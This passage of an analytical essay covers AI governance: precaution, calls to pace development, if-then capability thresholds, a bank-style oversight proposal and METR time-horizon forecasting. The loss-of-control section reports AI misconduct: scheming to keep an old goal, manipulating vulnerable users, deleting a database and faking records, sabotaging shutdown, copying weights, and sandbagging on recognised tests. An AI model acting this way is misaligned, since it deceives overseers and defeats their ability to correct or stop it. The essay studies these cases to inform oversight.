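The government put $135 million into vaccine production and vaccinated about 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner report that, according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the stockpile. It should have, because a faster plan for distributing the vaccine might have made it safe enough to wait.

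### Precaution creates risks too

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions also carry risks. A ban may push people towards a worse substitute or deprive them of something that would have saved lives. If the precautionary principle forbids every step that nobody has proved safe, it forbids the ban as well, and so gives no guidance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the harm that delaying AI might cause. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also warns that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, the harm from delay (C) includes lost lives, and a badly designed slowdown could increase the danger.

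Precaution need not mean a ban. In the 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites, which food companies use to cure meat, can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban would have replaced one risk with another. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required companies to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical that inhibits the carcinogens from forming. Within a year of a monitoring programme starting, almost no bacon had detectable levels of the carcinogens. AI regulators may not always find such a fix, but they can look for one before they ban anything.

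The risks on the two sides may also differ in kind. A society that gets a medicine five years late can recover, although the patients who died waiting cannot. But after extinction, nobody would be left to recover. Sunstein himself has defended a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, and Kolt and colleagues would reserve precaution for risks likely to spread quickly and exponentially. Sunstein's objection defeats the demand that developers prove safety first, but not a comparison of both sides, as long as C and L include all the risks.

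The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. This doesn't answer Sunstein's argument, which would hold even if no company had money at stake.

### The calls to act now

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning AI behaviours and uses too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The campaign doesn't endorse specific red lines, but its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can replicate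 themselves without human authorization.

The organizers argue that waiting would leave less room for effective action, and that rival states have agreed on such limits before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. But inspectors can count chemical weapons, whereas experts may disagree about whether a test shows that a model could replicate itself. The organizers also cite treaties that the largest military powers refused to join, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers. Their plan is more modest than the headline demand, as they hope for a UN resolution or a ministerial statement by the end of 2026 that would open negotiations.

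In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

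The signatories want to raise e2 in the rule, because waiting would be less dangerous if governments had a way to slow everyone down later. The request would require little sacrifice, so Sunstein's objection hardly applies to it, but granting it would not slow development by itself. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The American government could already delay individual releases, and export controls had led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, but slowing development across companies and countries is much harder.

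Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to governments. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each has reason to race whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone takes the full loss and prevents little of the harm, so its e1 is small. In a 4 September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws still asked the companies to coordinate. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

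Amodei's essay, published eight days later, went further than the employees had. He wants companies to slow down improving capabilities so that work to reduce risks can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons as AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally cooperating with authoritarian states where feasible. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he is not asking for a moratorium.

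A slowdown reduces the risk only if somebody uses the extra time well. Amodei would spend it on testing and on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If that work fails, the slowdown only delays the danger. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers therefore found pacing "nowhere near enough" and wanted to stop the technology, while others dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public.

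Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Vance's suspicion of large firms that ask for regulation therefore applies to Anthropic too. Its commercial interest is a good reason to have someone outside the industry write the limits, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

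The international part of the plan has met resistance in both the United States and China. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. If so, American companies could slow down for a while without China's agreement, but their lead would shrink the longer they did.

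## Fixing the response in advance with thresholds

People who can't agree to slow AI development now may still agree on what would make a slowdown necessary. They can describe a dangerous capability before any model has it and decide what a developer must do once a model does. A developer makes an if-then commitment by promising that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are.

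Fixing the response in advance is still a form of waiting, but its supporters hope that preparing before the warning comes will make late action nearly as effective as early action.

### The six steps of a trigger

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he works through a six-step example about a model that could advise someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon.

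1. **Threat model.** Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for the expert would give many more people a realistic chance.
2. **Capability.** The developer or regulator describes the dangerous ability precisely enough to test for it. Karnofsky suggests the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
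3. **Test.** In the ideal experiment, one group of novices would attempt the work with the model and another without it. Nobody can run that safely, so testers set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more often, just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.
4. **Safety margin.** Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and later improvements may add to its abilities. The response therefore starts when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.
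5. **Safeguard.** Even determined users must reliably fail to get dangerous help from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A team of specialists tries to break the protections against misuse, and certifies them only if it fails.
6. **Halt.** A developer that can't provide these safeguards doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

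The third step causes the most trouble. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could provide that guidance. Under the margin, a developer acts when it can't rule out the capability, as several companies did in 2025, but it may then pay for safeguards against a capability that its model doesn't have.

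Karnofsky describes one way to improve the tests that are easy to run. A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by chat. Researchers can then see where the novices most need help and turn those exchanges into questions for real models. If the novices fail even with an expert's help, the threat model may be wrong.

The fifth step also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the model's refusal training. For a model whose weights would otherwise be published, the safeguard would have to be a ban on publishing them. Karnofsky leaves open whether such a ban would be justified, since open models can have large benefits.

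### From a proposal to company frameworks

The idea of using tests as a warning came before the idea of fixing the response in advance. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to. The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind, where several of them worked, presented this as an "early warning system for novel AI risks".

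Under the proposal, a developer planning a large training run would first test smaller models and try to forecast the large model's results. It would then repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. A sufficiently concerning result would justify delaying or pausing the run. But Shevlane and colleagues didn't define "sufficiently concerning", and they offered a choice of responses, from studying the problem to training a weaker model. If-then commitments try to specify in advance which results require a response and what that response will be.

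Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). These early frameworks differed in how firmly they fixed the response. OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and barred further development above "high". Google DeepMind's first version listed dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case.

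Also in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop their own shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

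The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted 20 signatories, of which eight, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework.

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but a company can do this without setting a trigger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding is that the commitments are too vague for readers to easily predict what a company will do, judge whether the planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether the company kept its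 word.

Karnofsky hoped that companies would first learn which commitments worked and that legislators would then base rules on them, perhaps as soon as 2026. Legislators have started writing rules, but Stelling and colleagues observe that these rules build the companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements. A company with a vague framework can comply without committing itself to much.

### What the threshold should measure

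A trigger can be based on training compute, capability, estimated risk or observed incidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the first three. As an example of the fourth, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a serious enough report could lead regulators to ban a training method.

| Basis of the threshold | What it can reveal early | What it misses |
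|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which models may need scrutiny, even before training starts | Dangerous models that needed little compute |
| Capability | What a model could help people do, before release | The number of willing attackers, society's defences, and abilities that testers fail to elicit |
| Estimated risk | How much harm to expect, counting attackers and defences as well as the model | Any route to harm that the analysts left out |
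| Observed incidents | A real weakness, before it causes something worse | A first incident that is already a catastrophe, and incidents that nobody reports |

Koessler and colleagues would make capability the main trigger, because testers can measure it more reliably than risk, and would use compute only as a first filter. The EU's AI Act uses compute in roughly this way, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

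Estimated risk would be the best basis for thresholds if anyone could estimate it well. Other industries use it. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But AI analysts have few past incidents to work from, and companies that must stay under a limit have a reason to produce low estimates.

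Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help choose the capability threshold, and then making decisions mainly on capability. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a government will accept at most one additional successful weapons attack per century because of a model, or 0.01 a year. The limit on the model's contribution is then

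attempts per year × increase in the chance of success ≤ 0.01.

If analysts expect five attempts a year, the model can be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points. If they expect fifty, the limit falls to 0.02 points. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, and the governments with the best intelligence about attackers know less about the models than the companies do. The right capability threshold could easily be ten times higher or lower than the chosen one, which is why Koessler and colleagues would not rely on the risk estimate alone.

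The same arithmetic makes Karnofsky's 10 percent look high. With five attempts a year, all by people who would otherwise almost certainly fail, a freely available model just below that level would lead to about one successful attack every two years. He offered the figure only as an example, and a safety margin would lower it, but a threshold that sounds cautious can still allow a lot of harm.

A threshold also needs a baseline. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most company frameworks measure the risk a new model adds compared with AI models already available, rather than compared with a world without AI. Suppose the limit is a 0.2 percentage point increase in the chance of a successful attack, and each new model adds 0.1 to the one before. No release crosses the limit, but after ten releases the chance has risen by a full point. Measuring from a fixed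 baseline without AI would prevent this, but it would also make the latest developer responsible for the risk added by its competitors' earlier releases. At least for catastrophic risks, that seems the lesser problem.

### A proposal borrowed from banking

Most of these thresholds apply to one model at one company. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026), Pranav Mehta argues that some dangers build up across the whole industry. For example, if somebody finds a way around the safeguards on one company's agent, the same trick may work on similar agents elsewhere before those companies can react. Mehta proposes a warning system modelled on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It would begin with the models that companies use internally, which are among the least regulated.

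In the first part of the system, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government clearinghouse. Staff there would rank the reports by severity, check whether other companies have the same problem, and send each report to one of four specialist groups. These would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan ready, such as isolating the model from the network. In the United States, Mehta would give the work to two Commerce Department bodies, but neither can currently compel companies to report, so the scheme would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

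The second part uses three measures to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has only limited access to the model.
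- **Alignment Robustness Score** records, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that figure by the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the clearinghouse uses the upper ends of its estimates, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier.

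Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but only 588 count after the discounts, short of the required 1,000. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the 0.75 required for the tier. The company must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, add no users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

The weights also reward giving evaluators more access. Fully independent testers would have to work 1,030 hours to supply the missing 412 hours if they had only a limited interface, like the government institute in the example. With full access to the model's internals, they would need only 412.

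The first measure is flawed because Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. If a competitor builds an agent twice as autonomous, this agent's score falls by half even though this agent is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers the relative scale appropriate for supervising a whole sector, but unless the clearinghouse also lowers its tier boundaries, older agents will move into less strict tiers as the industry becomes more dangerous.

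### How far the parallel with Basel III goes

Basel III is the set of international bank standards that regulators agreed on after the crisis. Mehta matches six features of bank regulation with counterparts for AI.

| In banking | For AI |
|---|---|
| Banks hold more capital against riskier assets | Companies do more testing and accept tighter controls on riskier deployments |
| The most systemically important banks face stricter rules | So do the most systemically important AI companies |
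| Regulators can require extra capital during credit booms | Controls tighten when capabilities surge |
| Banks publish standardized information on their risks | Companies publish compute use, safety results and incident counts |
| Banks prepare "living wills" for their own failure | Companies prepare plans to shut down or retire dangerous models |
| Central banks employ technical experts | A government unit employs machine learning experts |

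The third parallel is the least convincing. Regulators can release a bank's extra capital after a boom because the bank needs it to absorb losses, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when progress slows. The clearinghouse should therefore relax its rules only if safeguards have caught up, even though Mehta may be right that rules which relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

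Mehta acknowledges other limits. AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, and no market continuously reprices their risk. AI also changes over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody can do anything comparable once a misaligned system has spread. He accepts that his ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises first. All the cutoffs in his example are illustrative.

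Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail:

- The industry could capture the regulator.
- The government could abuse the system, for example to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour.
- Only large companies might be able to afford compliance.
- Countries that don't take part could become havens.
- Strict rules could slow useful research or push it underground.
- Companies could race to pass a milestone before the rules tighten, or hide their progress.
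- Companies could improve their scores without reducing the risk.

Mehta considers the last the most important structurally, because it happened in banking. Banks calculated their own risk weights and chose favourable assumptions. Regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta would likewise have the clearinghouse score autonomy and reach from standard tables and publish the result beside the company's own.

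Bank regulation suggests a further protection. Giannetti (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, describes how Basel III added limits on leverage and liquidity to the older capital rules. A leverage limit doesn't depend on risk weights, so a bank can't loosen it by calling its assets safe. Training compute could serve as a similar backstop for AI, crude but harder to manipulate than a test score. Giannetti also finds that bank rules have become steadily more complex since 1990, which makes Mehta's worry about small companies more pressing.

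The three measures cover recent weeks or quarters, so they could register a sudden jump too late. Mehta would therefore also have the controls tightened as soon as a test gives a dangerous result, which reintroduces the ordinary capability trigger.

### Whether agreement beforehand is worth much

Karnofsky's main argument for triggers is political. People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon can support it because it should lead to safeguards soon, and those who think they are decades away can support it because it should require little more than some testing.

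This is a good argument, but it understates the burden sceptics would have to accept. A safety margin means that some safeguards will take effect when the capability they guard against is absent. Preparation also costs money before any trigger is met. Anthropic has said several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. A sceptic might still find this less burdensome than a pause.

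Koessler and colleagues add that once a company has finished its model, it has strong incentives to decide that the risk was acceptable after all. A threshold set in advance makes that harder to do openly, but the company can still dispute the test result or rewrite a voluntary framework, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Critics reply that the levels are arbitrary. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), on predicting financial crises, suggests a way to choose them, which is to decide how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. If a missed crisis costs M, a false alarm costs F and the estimated probability is p, a warning is worthwhile when

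p·M > (1 − p)·F.

If a missed crisis does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, policymakers should act whenever the probability of a crisis is above 5 percent. The threshold then follows from a judgement about relative harm, which people can debate. Researchers can check a banking model's probabilities against past crises, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check AI risk estimates against.

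The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". Models have since shown such behavior, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause now. The condition is very loose and was chosen after the event. But the example shows how easily people get used to something that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write down the exact test and score along with the capability.

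Developers can also game tests. Shevlane and colleagues compare training a model to pass them to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A developer can also do this by accident if test questions end up in the training data. Keeping some tests private helps with both problems. Researchers have also shown that leading models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, and private tests don't help much with that.

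Nobody can write a trigger for a danger they haven't thought of, and this objection has no good answer. Karnofsky concedes it, and adds that triggers suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Some safeguards do protect against more than the listed risks. For example, strong security for a model's weights makes the model harder to steal, whatever the thief wants it for. But the developer will install that security in time only if one of the listed triggers happens to be met before the unforeseen danger arises.

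## Tracking trends continuously, and how this compares with thresholds

Whether a trigger comes early enough depends on how fast the indicator is rising, which takes repeated measurements to find out. The best-known series of such measurements in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### How METR builds a time horizon

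The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. The participants are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in roughly two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

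An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it. For a task of length h, it can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b).

H is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50 percent. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon, and 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

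Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that regular doubling fitted the data much better than linear growth.

### One series, three doubling times

The 2025 paper estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the series with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the estimate now depended heavily on the trend line's start date.

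| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The choice of tasks matters too. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

A doubling may also not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so the estimated doubling time of 131 days includes this easier range and may be too short for harder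 tasks.

So far, though, forecasters have had more trouble with underestimating progress. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already somewhat above the long-run trend. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was close to the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure and had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

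In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

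### The British cyber series

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded both trends. An eightfold rise takes 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second, so the revision alone shortened the expected warning time by about ten months.

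The institute also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations. By 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's AI minister said it was originally expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

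The simulation had no human defenders and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't prove that AI can break into any well-protected organization. They also aren't enough to calculate a new doubling time. When one model fails every attempt and its successor passes every run, the test shows that capability has risen past a certain level, but not by how much.

### Warning signs without a curve

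Some dangers have no quantity to plot. American intelligence analysts faced this problem in the Cold War, when they wanted warning of an attack before any missile launched. They used a method they called indications and warning, in which they listed what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and watched for it.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, applies it to loss of control. The report uses this term for a situation in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An *indicator* is a possible sign for analysts to watch for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the sign has appeared. The report proposes seven indicators.

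| Indicator | Possible sign | Documented sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply | In a test, Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to keep its old goal |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users | In research, models targeted the few users open to manipulation and behaved well with the rest |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | A coding assistant deleted a live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records |
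| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or correction | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond set limits | No case assigned |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | A game-playing agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect |
| Model and behaviour drift | Losing alignment gradually during use | A Stanford and Berkeley study suggested that safety-trained models may do this |

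Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared, but they don't assign any of their cases to unauthorized resource acquisition. Some would fit, such as those in which models tried to copy their own weights to another server.

Analysts then judge the warning level by where the signs appear, how often, how many occur together, and whether people can still correct the system:

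- **Level 0:** no signs.
- **Level 1:** signs only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators in the same system.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
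- **Level 5:** control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale.

These criteria can conflict. The deleted database was an isolated incident in real use, which suggests level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in that incident, which meets one of the criteria for level 4, and they don't make clear whether meeting one is enough. The July attack on Hugging Face is also hard to place, because it began in a test but damaged a real company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and don't attach a particular response to any level.

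The method lets officials monitor dangers that have no score, and it requires them to write down in advance what would worry them. They can't use it to forecast dates, because nobody can calculate how long it takes to get from level 2 to level 4.

### From a doubling time to a lead time

With a numerical series, they can calculate one. If an indicator doubles every D days, stands at H today and becomes a concern at T, the time left is

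t = D · log₂(T/H).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose, for example, that today's best model has a horizon of 4 hours and policymakers want a safeguard in force before any model reaches 32 hours. That leaves three doublings. If the safeguard takes 365 days to put in place, they must start by the time the horizon reaches T / 2^(365/D), where T is the 32-hour threshold and D is the doubling time in days.

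| Doubling time | Time until 32 hours | Horizon at which a 365-day response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 267 days | 1.9 hours |
| 131 days | 393 days | 4.6 hours |
| 196.5 days | About 590 days | 8.8 hours |

At 4 hours, the policymakers are already 98 days late on the fastest estimate, but they have 28 days to spare on the middle one and about 225 on the slowest. The uncertainty in the middle estimate alone could make them late, since a doubling time between 107 and 161 days leaves them between 321 and 483 days.

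An error in the present level usually affects the projected date less. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the date is earlier by one doubling time, or three to six months. But a very uncertain measurement can still make the projection useless. With a doubling time of 131 days, the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 puts a 32-hour horizon about 340 days away, while the high end is already well past 32 hours.

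The choice of data series can matter even more. Naam compares METR-style projections with data on the work AI does inside companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The benchmark projection is 33 times the OpenAI figure, or about five doublings. If the danger depends on how well AI does messy real work, it could therefore arrive almost two years later than the benchmark implies. It would arrive later still if Naam is right that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly.

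OpenAI's figures do show fast growth, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent to 46 percent between March and October 2026. Whichever series policymakers choose, they have to state T on the same scale as H, because 32 hours on METR's tasks is not equivalent to 32 hours of work at OpenAI.

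### The same series under two rules

Suppose a government can follow one of two rules. Under a threshold rule, it starts the 365-day response when a model's horizon reaches 32 hours. Under a trend rule, it starts as soon as the estimated time left is 365 days or less. The horizon is 4 hours on day 0, and the government knows the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 32 hours | Response in force under the threshold rule | Response in force under the trend rule |
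|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Day 267 | Day 632 | Day 365 |
| 131 days | Day 393 | Day 758 | Day 393 |
| 196.5 days | Day 590 | Day 955 | Day 590 |

Under the threshold rule, the response is a year late in every row. With the middle doubling time, the horizon has grown to about 220 hours by then. Under the trend rule, the response arrives on time except in the fastest case, where less than a year was left at the start.

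Setting the trigger below the danger point gives the government more time to respond, but each halving of the trigger level gains only one doubling time. On the fastest trend, a trigger at 16 hours starts the response 89 days earlier, and the government needs 365 days. To gain a full year, it would have to set the trigger at 1.9, 4.6 or 8.8 hours, depending on the doubling time. Anyone who picks a safety margin for a slow response is therefore implicitly forecasting the doubling time. If the government chooses 4.6 hours and the doubling time then shortens to 89 days, the trigger fires on day 19 and the response is still 117 days late.

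Forecasting matters little when the response is fast. A developer that tests a model before release, for example, can withhold it the same day. Thresholds fail when the response takes months, as it does when a company has to secure its model weights or a legislature has to pass a law.

One weakness of a trend rule is that horizons don't rise smoothly but jump when a company releases a better model. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, released two months earlier. A jump that size brings the forecast date forward by a full doubling time, so a government that thought it had 450 days left might suddenly have fewer than 365. Measurement adds further delay, because each METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some models.

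### Notice without a duty

The trend rule in the table also assumes that the government obeys it, but a trend doesn't require anyone to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's deputy technology chief advised organizations to take unneeded systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The advice is sensible, but organizations that have ignored it for years can keep ignoring it.

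A threshold can create a duty, at least for a company that has promised to respect it. Anthropic has set one at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and full monitoring of its internal development work. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. It then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks.

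METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's own index was 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR thought about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying the threshold seems to have "already been crossed". Others could reasonably disagree, because if AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it alone would raise the pace to only about 1.7 times. METR calls both numbers very uncertain.

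This dispute hardly matters for deciding when to prepare. At an estimated 1.7 or 1.9, the preparations for 2 should be almost finished. But the duty depends entirely on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and METR's estimate does not itself oblige the company to act. Outsiders can't easily settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

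### Letting the trend date the preparation

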